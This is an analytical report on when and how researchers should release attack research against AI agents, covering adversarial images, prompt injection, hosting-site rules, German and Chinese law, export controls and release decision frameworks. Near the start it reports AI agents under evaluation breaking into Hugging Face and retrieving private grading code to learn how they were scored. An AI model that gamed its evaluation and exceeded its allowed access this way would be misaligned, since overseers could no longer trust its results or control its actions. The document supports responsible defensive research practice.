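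Outsiders also have to trust the host, Gray Swan AI, which ran the competition, built the benchmark and offers security testing. Some of the developers whose models it ranked sponsored the competition. The paper gives detailed results, but nobody outside the group can rerun the private attacks to check the ranking. An independent laboratory with access to the full set could check it without publishing any of the attacks.

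In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. As far as the independent evaluator METR could tell, they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reported that five agents also retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers. Anyone who hosts private test material therefore has to protect it and the grading code from the agents being tested, as well as from people.

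### Making the examples harmless

A team can also publish a working attack with a harmless goal. If the original text tells an agent to send a password to the attacker's website, the published version can name a site at example.com instead. Internet standards reserve this domain for documentation, so no attacker can register it and collect what a hijacked agent sends. This limits the damage if a researcher's agent obeys the published text by accident.

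Replacing the malicious address in a published example does little to stop a deliberate attacker, who can put in another within seconds. Adversarial images are harder to repurpose, because changing the goal means running the optimisation again. A team with an attack like WebMirage could publish images that steer an agent towards a harmless button. Defenders could then test detectors on real examples, while an attacker without the code could not simply edit the images to serve a harmful goal.

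AgentHarm's tools are harmless too. Its imitation email function, for example, sends nothing and only returns a made-up reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues also left out real people's names and addresses, but one of their printed examples gives a fictional forger a yahoo.com email address that might belong to someone. If anyone connected the task to a real email account, the agent could ask a stranger for a forged passport. An address at a reserved domain would have avoided this.

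Harmless versions may also give misleading results. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation tools make their tasks easier and less realistic. With prompt injections, an agent that would refuse to send a password to an unknown site may still open example.com, so the harmless version would make the attack look more dangerous than it is. The team can test both versions, publish both success rates and release only the harmless examples.

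### Marker strings and licences

AgentHarm's repository contains a canary string, a sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the string, and a correct answer suggests that the model was trained on the file.

A marker string is easy to add, but it keeps tasks out of training data only if developers look for it, and it is lost when somebody copies the tasks into a blog post or another dataset without it. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test whether theirs works. They thought memorising the public tasks would probably not help a model much, because the scoring checks a series of actions rather than a single answer. A marker string also does not stop an attacker. A team that adds one should state next to it whether the team objects to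 developers training defences on the attacks or only wants to keep the test valid.

Responsible-use licences also depend on cooperation. They let people copy a file on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes. Sheng and colleagues, for example, worked with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that come with such conditions. A criminal can ignore these conditions, as he could the licence promised for the hard-label attack, but they may deter a cautious company that wants to test its own product. The agreement that IBBIS asks users to sign could contain the same conditions and still be more effective, because IBBIS knows who signed it and can refuse that person the next file.

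## When can hosting sites or the law block a release?

Even after a team has settled its release plan, the website hosting the files can remove them, regardless of the team's ethics appendix. In some countries, publishing an attack tool can also be a crime, or sending it abroad can require a licence.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub's present rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when several hacking groups were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through four newly disclosed flaws. VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that the independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted a demonstration exploit that combined two of them. Microsoft had released fixes about a week earlier, but many servers still lacked them. GitHub took the code down within hours, saying that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

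Jang accepted the removal. He said he had wanted to give people a last chance to patch, and that the code needed some changes before it would run. But according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, some researchers accused GitHub of tolerating exploits for other companies' patched software while protecting its owner, Microsoft. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins replied that GitHub had removed exploits for non-Microsoft products too. The removal had limited effect because the code stayed up on competing sites such as GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021).

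Seven weeks later, Hanley (2021) proposed in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* that GitHub separate actively harmful content from code stored there for research. GitHub adopted the change after a month of public comment. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub acknowledged that the older wording could be read as hostile to dual-use projects.

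Today GitHub explicitly allows exploit code for research and assumes the code's authors mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. If attackers abuse a research file very widely and use GitHub to deliver it, GitHub may temporarily restrict that file, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. Authors can appeal.

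Under these rules, GitHub's 2021 reason would probably not be enough on its own, because the attackers would also have to be using GitHub to distribute the exploit. Jang's code would still have been at risk because he posted it as a "gist", a page for short snippets. GitHub can't put a gist behind a login, so it may remove one completely. Using an ordinary repository reduces this risk, while packaging an attack for npm, GitHub's registry of installable JavaScript code, increases it because GitHub regards npm as a place for running code, not for research.

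A different GitHub rule can apply to jailbreak datasets. It bans projects designed to make AI models produce sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its authors configure it. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (GitHub, 2024) presented the rule as an extension of the company's approach to exploits, so researchers should have a reasonable defence for a jailbreak dataset meant for testing safeguards.

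### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's written rules are stricter. Its content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. Neither ban, as quoted there, makes an exception for research. Another clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, lets the company act against content outside the listed categories. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also allow it to remove any content it has concerns about, at its sole discretion.

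In practice, Hugging Face seems more tolerant than its policy. Young and Moody keep their collection of requests for malicious code there, though a literal reading of the policy could exclude every entry. Its presence doesn't prove that Hugging Face approved it, since the company may never have looked. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, putting it behind an access gate or disabling it. An owner who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

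According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so someone who reports a dangerous attack dataset may also draw attention to it.

Dataset owners can restrict access themselves, but the default setting provides little protection. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the gate automatically admits anyone who shares a username and email address. A team that wants to vet people has to turn on manual approval. The team can also block users after admitting them.

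### Code, images and injection text

Neither host has a rule written for attacks on AI agents, so the table gives the most plausible reading of the general rules.

| Material | GitHub | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | Allowed for research | At risk if its design suggests unauthorised access |
| Folder of adversarial images | Allowed for research | Probably allowed |
| Injection text stored in a dataset | Allowed for research | Probably allowed, with more risk if it steals data |
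| Injection text planted for someone else's agent | Banned without permission | Probably banned |

WebMirage's code makes an agent click the wrong product, which is neither technical harm as GitHub defines it nor clearly unauthorised access. Code that makes an agent reveal passwords is closer to what Hugging Face bans. Finished attack images are likely to attract less attention on either site, because they look like ordinary pictures to a moderator who doesn't know what they do.

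Whether injection text is allowed depends more on where it is posted than on what it says. GitHub forbids using its servers to try to gain unauthorised access to any service, account or data. It allows tests under a bug bounty, but only if they affect no one except the organisation that authorised them. A researcher may therefore store a malicious comment in a dataset, but may not post it in a stranger's project to test whether the project's agent follows it. Enforcement is patchy, since most of the live attacks that Nakibly and Babo found stayed online.

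Malicious text in a repository's own README is harder to classify. GitHub recommends that authors describe harmful content in a README disclaimer, but a coding agent may disregard that disclaimer, just as it may disregard Nakibly and Babo's written warning.

### Germany's offence of preparing a hack

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare certain computer offences by producing, obtaining, distributing or otherwise making available a program whose purpose is to commit them. The offences are gaining unauthorised access to protected data, intercepting data, altering data and computer sabotage. Putting a program in a public repository would count as making it available.

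The leading interpretation is the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) decision *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The court held that a program is covered only if someone wrote or modified it intending to use it for one of these crimes, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. Suitability for crime is not enough, so dual-use tools are outside the offence.

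One complainant was a professor who put security tools on his home page for his students. Anyone could download them, and he believed that a few students misused them. The court found that the law didn't cover him, because the tools were suitable for crime but not designed for it. Another complainant managed penetration tests and obtained real malware from dubious forums. That software could meet the purpose test, but he was not preparing a crime, since his clients had agreed to the tests.

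Most legal scholars held that the intent test requires only that a person expects somebody to use the program for a crime and accepts this. The court added that a finding of acceptance needs concrete evidence. A research team that publishes attack code knows that somebody might misuse it, so the purpose test protects the team better than the intent test does.

Code that academics write to demonstrate a weakness should pass the purpose test. Nakibly and Babo's collection is legally riskier under German law, because criminals wrote some of its attacks to commit crimes. If such text counts as a program, anyone who republishes it would have to rely on their lack of criminal intent.

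Whether it counts is uncertain, as is most of the law's application to AI models. An adversarial image is not a program in the ordinary sense, although the code that generates it is. The access offence requires overcoming a safeguard that protects data. WebMirage opens no protected data, and an injection that steals a password works through an agent that already has access to it. AgentHijack's attacks fit the law better, because deleting a folder or stopping a service resembles data alteration or sabotage. The court also mentions a similarly worded provision on computer fraud in section 263a, which might cover an image that diverts a purchase. No German court appears to have decided any of these points.

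Germany's reform of its computer crime law has been slow and was still pending in August 2026. The justice ministry's draft law (BMJ, 2024) tried to separate legitimate security research from crime. It left section 202c unchanged because a new exemption for access to data was meant to protect the preparatory work as well, as heise's *The new cybercriminal law* explains. In the German Informatics Society paper *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) want the law to stop punishing the production and distribution of hacking tools and punish their criminal use instead.

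Other European countries have gone further, but mostly to protect people who report flaws. Portugal exempts well-meaning hackers who have no financial motive, cause no damage and report promptly. Belgium also requires prompt reporting, to its national cybersecurity centre. These conditions suit a researcher who finds a hole in one company's system but are a poor fit for a team that publishes a general attack on many models. Poland's exemption for people who act solely to secure systems is broader and might help such a team.

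Germany introduced Section 202c partly to implement the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States, Canada and Japan also signed, so similar laws exist in other countries. Article 6 of the convention covers programs designed primarily for computer crime and requires an intent that they be used for it. It expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

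### China's rules on publishing vulnerabilities

China regulates publication more directly. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect in September 2021 and apply to anyone who finds or publishes flaws in hardware and software. A researcher may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a remedy, unless the researcher and the maker jointly assess the need and the authorities review the case. The rules also forbid releasing tools made specifically to exploit such flaws for activities that endanger network security. The ban on tools depends on the tool's purpose, as in German law, but the ban on early publication applies whatever the researcher intends.

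The exception for early publication applies case by case and does not exempt research in general. An agent that runs in a browser is software, so a parsing bug in it would plausibly fall under the rules. It is less clear whether a model's tendency to misread pictures is a "vulnerability" in a product. If it is, a team whose attack has no fix could wait years to publish.

The regulations also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A team in China could warn a foreign developer about a flaw in the developer's agent, but on a plain reading it could not send the same report to CERT/CC in the United States.

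### Export controls

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software", and the EU applies the same controls through Regulation 2021/821. Sending a listed item out of the EU, including electronically, requires a licence. Whether an item is listed depends on what it is designed to do, not on the exporter's motives.

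The list mainly covers systems that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, along with some technical knowledge for developing it. Broadly, intrusion software gets past a device's defences to extract or change data, or to make a program carry out outside instructions. The definition was written for software that changes how a program executes. A prompt injection nearly fits the last part of it in everyday language, but an injection is text that a model reads while its program runs normally. A penetration-testing agent that builds and delivers exploits is much more likely to be covered than WebMirage's image generator. No regulator seems to have given guidance on attacks against AI models.

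Two exemptions matter to researchers. Since 2017 the list has excluded technical knowledge exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The disclosure exemption covers communication with people who fix a flaw or coordinate its repair, so it may not cover sharing that knowledge with a colleague abroad who wants to test a new defence. The controls also exclude software "in the public domain", meaning anyone may obtain it and pass it on freely.

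Because of the second exemption, export law can make a cautious release harder than a public one. A team that posts its attack code for everyone is probably outside the controls, but sharing the same code privately with three vetted laboratories on other continents may require a licence if the code is on the list.

### Do these laws hinder defenders?

Researchers have long objected that export controls hinder defensive work across borders, including sharing vulnerabilities and running international bug bounties (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*). After protests from researchers and large companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to adopt the 2013 controls as written, and their scope was narrowed to permit harmless security work. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the constitutional court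 that a national ban mainly burdens people who obey it, because criminals can still get their tools from foreign websites.

Supporters of restrictions answer that the state should act early because attack code is easy to copy. The German government argued in the debate over section 202c that hacking tools spread anonymously and are simple to use, so the state can fight the danger effectively only by punishing their distribution. Happe and colleagues also argue that researchers should not openly publish a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, and they suggest review boards to assess such work before publication.

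The supporters' argument is stronger for finished commercial spying tools, which have a seller whom a state can license or prosecute, than for free academic code with copies in many countries. The narrower wording also addresses much of the objection in principle, but researchers unsure of the law may still stay silent. Petersen and colleagues report that fear of prosecution leads some people in Germany to report flaws through the Chaos Computer Club or the national cybersecurity agency instead of contacting the company. They also report that permission to test is hard to get. When one independent researcher in the EU asked makers for permission to test their products, 15% replied, and only about 13% of those asked allowed testing without restrictive conditions.

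## How should a research team decide what to release?

A release can be legal and follow the rules of the conference and the hosting site, but still do more harm than good. A stakeholder analysis like the one USENIX asked for identifies the people a release might affect, but the team still has to weigh their interests against one another. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. They disagree mainly about what to compare a release with, and about whether protecting many people can justify putting a few at risk.

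### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces its misuse on balance. They list two factors that affect how much publication helps attackers and five that affect how much it helps defenders. The last column of the table shows how these factors apply to WebMirage.

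| Factor | Question | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|
| *Attackers* | | |
| Possession without publication | Would they find the knowledge themselves or get it from one another? | Unknown, since nobody has measured how long a rebuild takes |
| Ability to use it | Would they read it, understand it and have everything else they need? | The code takes hardware and skill, a finished image almost none |
| *Defenders* | | |
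| Possession without publication | Did they already know about the problem? | In general yes, but perhaps not how often their own agent fails |
| Ability to use it | Can they apply what they read? | Large developers can, small ones may lack the staff |
| Resources for a solution | How many more people will work on a defence? | Probably few, as others rarely build on released security artefacts |
| Availability of a solution | Does a good defence exist? | Only partial ones |
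| Cost of spreading it | Can one organisation make the change for everyone? | Yes for a hosted agent, no for downloaded models |

Publication most helps attackers with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps highly capable people who came close to finding it themselves. Code matters more to the less capable, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps those who can't afford the training.

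Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI initially held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Researchers who published similar models borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. These arguments often work for software, where developers can usually patch a flaw quickly, but they work less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system.

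AI misuse often exploits habits that are hard to replace. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security.

They were thinking mainly of AI that people use against other people. An attack on an AI agent falls between their examples. A company can update a hosted agent as easily as a website, but it may have no good fix for a weakness in how the model reads images. Their doubts about applying lessons from software therefore apply to finding a defence, but much less to distributing one. They also consider only effects on security, so a team that concludes publishing would slightly harm security overall might still publish for the scientific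 value.

### What does the release add, and to what?

Marginal-risk reasoning starts from what attackers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into six steps for open-weight models. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies did not fully cover them.

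The steps can lead to very different answers. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this. They judged the added risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let non-experts target a particular person. They acknowledge that their method can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

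The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Suppose a certain attack takes 30 days to build, and ten teams publish tools one after another, each cutting the remaining time by a tenth. The first tool saves attackers three days and the tenth saves them about one. Every team can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have cut the time to about ten and a half days.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same problem with AI models, where each release can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds to this concern, since it says each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deploying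 a model by comparison with competitors.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore both the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same work and the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with Kapoor and colleagues' method, which takes into account what is already available.

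Shevlane and Dafoe's rule seems right for future publications, since the other group may be using the same excuse. It goes too far for material that is already public, because withholding a near-copy doesn't make the original unavailable. Somebody should still keep track of the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline and set criteria in advance. Attack research has no such baseline or criteria, and a single team can't set them for the field.

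### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers who have a team's code carry out five successful attacks a day, and each costs its victim $200, so the damage is $1,000 a day. If the team publishes the code, outside researchers help with the defence and the developer finishes a fix 10 days sooner, which saves $10,000.

Publishing also gives attackers the code immediately. If they would otherwise need 30 days to rebuild it, publishing adds 30 days of attacks, or $30,000 of harm. That is more than the $10,000 of harm prevented by a fix that arrives 10 days sooner, so the team should withhold the code. If attackers would need only two days, publishing adds $2,000 of harm, and the team should publish. The table shows the calculation for a fix that takes 60 days without publication and 50 with it.

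| | Rebuilding takes 30 days | Rebuilding takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the team withholds the code | $30,000 (days 30 to 60) | $58,000 (days 2 to 60) |
| Damage if the team publishes it | $50,000 (days 0 to 50) | $50,000 (days 0 to 50) |
| Effect of publishing | $20,000 more damage | $8,000 less damage |

The break-even point is 10 days, the same as the time saved on the fix. The daily damage multiplies both sides, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. A team therefore doesn't need to estimate the damage from each attack, which is very hard, and can just compare the time saved on the fix with the time needed to rebuild the code. It can roughly estimate the rebuilding time by giving the paper to a colleague or an AI agent that hasn't seen the code. For some text-based jailbreaks, rebuilding the code took minutes.

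Uncertainty is a reason to withhold here. If the team thinks rebuilding will take either two days or 30 days, publishing is better on average only if the chance that it takes 30 days is below about 29%.

The calculation also assumes that publication attracts no new attackers. In the two-day case, an increase from 5 attacks a day to 5.8 would cancel the $8,000 gain. An increase of that size is plausible, because published code mostly helps people who could not have rebuilt it.

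Publishing may also be better compared with private disclosure than with secrecy. Suppose that sending the code privately to the developer would alone bring the fix forward by eight days. Publishing then saves only two more days, so it is worthwhile only if attackers could rebuild the code in less than two days. If no fix is possible, publishing saves nothing unless it prompts some other protection, such as a confirmation step before the agent pays.

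An estimate based on an average loss of $200 can miss rare, much larger losses. If publishing adds a 1% chance that someone hijacks a company's purchasing agent and steals $2 million, the expected harm rises by $20,000, more than twice the gain in the two-day case. Few teams could estimate that chance to within a factor of ten.

The sum also leaves out the fact that a team can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish, which is a reason to wait if the team expects to learn something soon. In the example, waiting costs at most $1,000 a day and wrongly publishing costs $20,000, so it is worth spending a few days on the rebuilding test unless the team is already fairly sure of the answer.

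### Who bears the losses?

Adding up dollars also ignores who gains and who loses, since the researchers get a cited paper while other people's customers lose the money. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses invented cases to show how people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do.

In one hypothetical case, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that extends patients' lives by ten years. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. If the researchers publish, some patients will live in fear and others will refuse the implant or have it removed. Publishing is wrong if judged by its consequences, because it only does harm. But patients have a right to make an informed choice, even if most would rather not know, so keeping quiet is wrong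 if judged by duties and rights.

The right to know supports telling users about a flaw that lets someone attack an AI agent, but it doesn't require giving anyone the attack code. Pan and colleagues took roughly this approach with FORGE. They described the attack because people already use research agents in journalism and decision-making, but they withheld the finished documents.

Rights can also count against a release. Kohno and colleagues note that if disclosure led to more compromised devices, a rights-based analysis would have to consider the owners' rights. A team that expects criminals to use its code on some shoppers can't simply offset that harm with the better defence that others will get later. This objection is weaker if the same shoppers would have been attacked anyway, so the team still needs to estimate how long attackers would take to rebuild the code themselves.

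Kohno and colleagues don't favour either approach. Like USENIX, they warn researchers not to decide first and justify the decision afterwards. A team could guard against this by writing down what each approach recommends before it chooses. It would also face uncertainty that the implant case removes, because researchers rarely know whether attackers have already found a flaw, or whether publication would make those attackers more comfortable using it.

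### Tools that improve after release

An estimate of harm can quickly go out of date when the artefact is an autonomous hacking agent. Happe and colleagues argue that such agents differ from older tools because nobody can fully predict or explain what the agents do, their possible impact is open-ended, and people with little skill can use them. Older tools had some of these properties, but they usually had other limits that kept the danger in check.

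A team can wait to release an ordinary exploit until the flaw it targets is fixed, but a hacking agent looks for whatever flaws it can find, so there is no particular fix to wait for. The agent can also improve without further work from the team. Happe and colleagues report that newer models raised the success rate of Cochise, one such agent, by a factor of 16 to 25. A team that had judged Cochise harmless because it rarely succeeded would have had to revise that judgement.

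Happe and colleagues conclude that researchers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. They accept that this contradicts the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure. They don't say how to measure either effect, so two teams could apply the rule to the same tool and reach different decisions.

Volunteers maintain cURL, a networking program that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 they received a record number of security reports, but the share that proved valid fell from about 15% to 5%, largely because people were submitting mistaken reports generated by AI. The maintainers stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The quality of the reports has since improved, but reading them still takes hours a day. No released attack tool was involved, but the case shows how automation can shift work onto people who had no say in it.

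Happe and colleagues want conferences to require a dual-use assessment with each paper. Authors would have to compare how much their work would help defenders with how much it would help attackers, describe the safeguards, and state whether they could reverse the release and how easily others could deploy the tool. The assessment would make authors justify what they publish, which the USENIX appendices do not do.

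### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when a company should release an AI model that can both find and repair software flaws. Releasing attack code, which the paper's game doesn't cover, creates a similar problem because it helps both attackers and defenders.

The company moves first and chooses how many weeks to reserve the model for defenders. A defender and an attacker then race on the same flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which about another 11% of users install it each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the shipped patch. Each step's chance of success depends on which model the player has. Every attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who still lack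 the patch. The company picks the delay that maximizes the defender's result minus a fixed penalty for each week the attacker has to wait.

The effect of a head start is clearest for a single flaw. At the success rates that Landolt and colleagues assign to Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit, and a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, longer than the defender's average.

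When the attacker and the defender received each new model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender ended up little better off. Attacks were about a quarter less frequent when Mythos Preview was reserved for the defender than when it was released publicly. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, giving the defender a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws for each of the four model upgrades they studied.

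In the case with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, but that number deserves little trust because five AI "experts", all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay without data. The advantage of going first is more believable because it follows from the defender having more steps to complete.

This supports sending attack code to defenders before anyone else, provided they can use the head start. In the game, a patch reaches every user about nine weeks after it ships. If nobody can write a patch, users are just as exposed when the head start ends. Defenders also get no head start if the code leaks.

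### A decision for each part

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, advises researchers to decide separately whether to release insights, data, models and code. For each, a team can set a release date, wait for a particular event, or set a date to reconsider. It also warns that a team may misjudge which parts are safe to release, allowing someone to rebuild the dangerous part from them.

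Suppose a team has made 1,000 adversarial images, 40 of which work on a commercial shopping agent that people use today. Each image has a label listing its intended harm, the settings that produced it and the models it worked on. The team also has the attack code and a simulated shop. It has warned the agent's developer, who has no fix yet. Some people support releasing this kind of material, and others support withholding it.

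*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) promises to release all its attack test cases, arguing that the benefit to security outweighs the risk of misuse. *Customization under Fire* (2026), which covers poisoned add-ons for image generators, offers its code only to verified researchers and platform security teams, for fear that others would use it before defences are in place.

| Part | Supporter of full publication | Supporter of restriction | Fact that could change their minds |
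|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Publish | Publish | It contains real customers' data |
| Attack code | Publish now | Developers and vetted researchers first | How long a rebuild from the paper takes |
| The 960 images | Publish | Publish after more tests | Whether they work on other agents in use |
| The 40 images | Publish, since users are already at risk | Developer and trusted testers only | Whether attackers have equally good images, or a fix is in use |
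| Success labels | Publish all | Publish totals, restrict the details | Whether the labels help to make better attacks |

Publishing the environment is an easy decision, and the team should do it. It should decide about the code next, because that choice affects all the others. Anyone with the code can make another 1,000 images and expect about 40 of them to work, so once the code is public, withholding the original 40 working images stops only people who can't run the code.

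If no fix is available, the team should give the code to the developer and to makers of similar agents, and set a date a few months away to reconsider wider release. Meanwhile, someone outside the team should try to rebuild the code from the paper. If an AI agent can do this in an afternoon, supporters of restriction have little reason to keep withholding the code. If skilled people are still failing after two months, supporters of full publication should accept that withholding it gives defenders useful time.

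The 960 images need more testing before release. An image that works one time in five has an 80% chance of failing a single test, but only about an 11% chance of failing ten in a row. The team should also try the images on other agents, especially those built on open-weight models. Even if the images fail all these tests, they may not stay harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a line of research by what it is likely to become. Some people thought GPT-2 was safe because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to solve that problem. If the images keep failing, the team should publish them, because they help others study why attacks fail.

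The team should keep the 40 working images from the public for now, but share them with the developer, who needs them, and with an independent tester, who can use them to confirm the 4% success rate. The team can also publish a warning that names the agent and gives the success rate. This would put pressure on the developer, who may otherwise have no reason to hurry while the images stay private. If the developer ignores the warning for months, or if similar images turn up in real attacks, the case for publishing the 40 images becomes much stronger.

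Withholding only the labels would protect very little, because an attacker picking at random from all 1,000 public images would find one that works after about 24 tries. The team therefore has to withhold the 40 images that work. It can publish the intended harm of the other 960 and each model's total success rate, but it should restrict the list of which images work on open-weight models that people still use in agents.

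The settings that produced the 40 working images are more sensitive, because they could show someone with the code how to make more. The team can test how much they help by generating a new batch with them. If about 4% of the new images work, as before, restricting the settings achieves almost nothing, and the team may as well publish them. If 20% work, the settings make the code five times as effective, and the team should restrict them for as long as it restricts the code.
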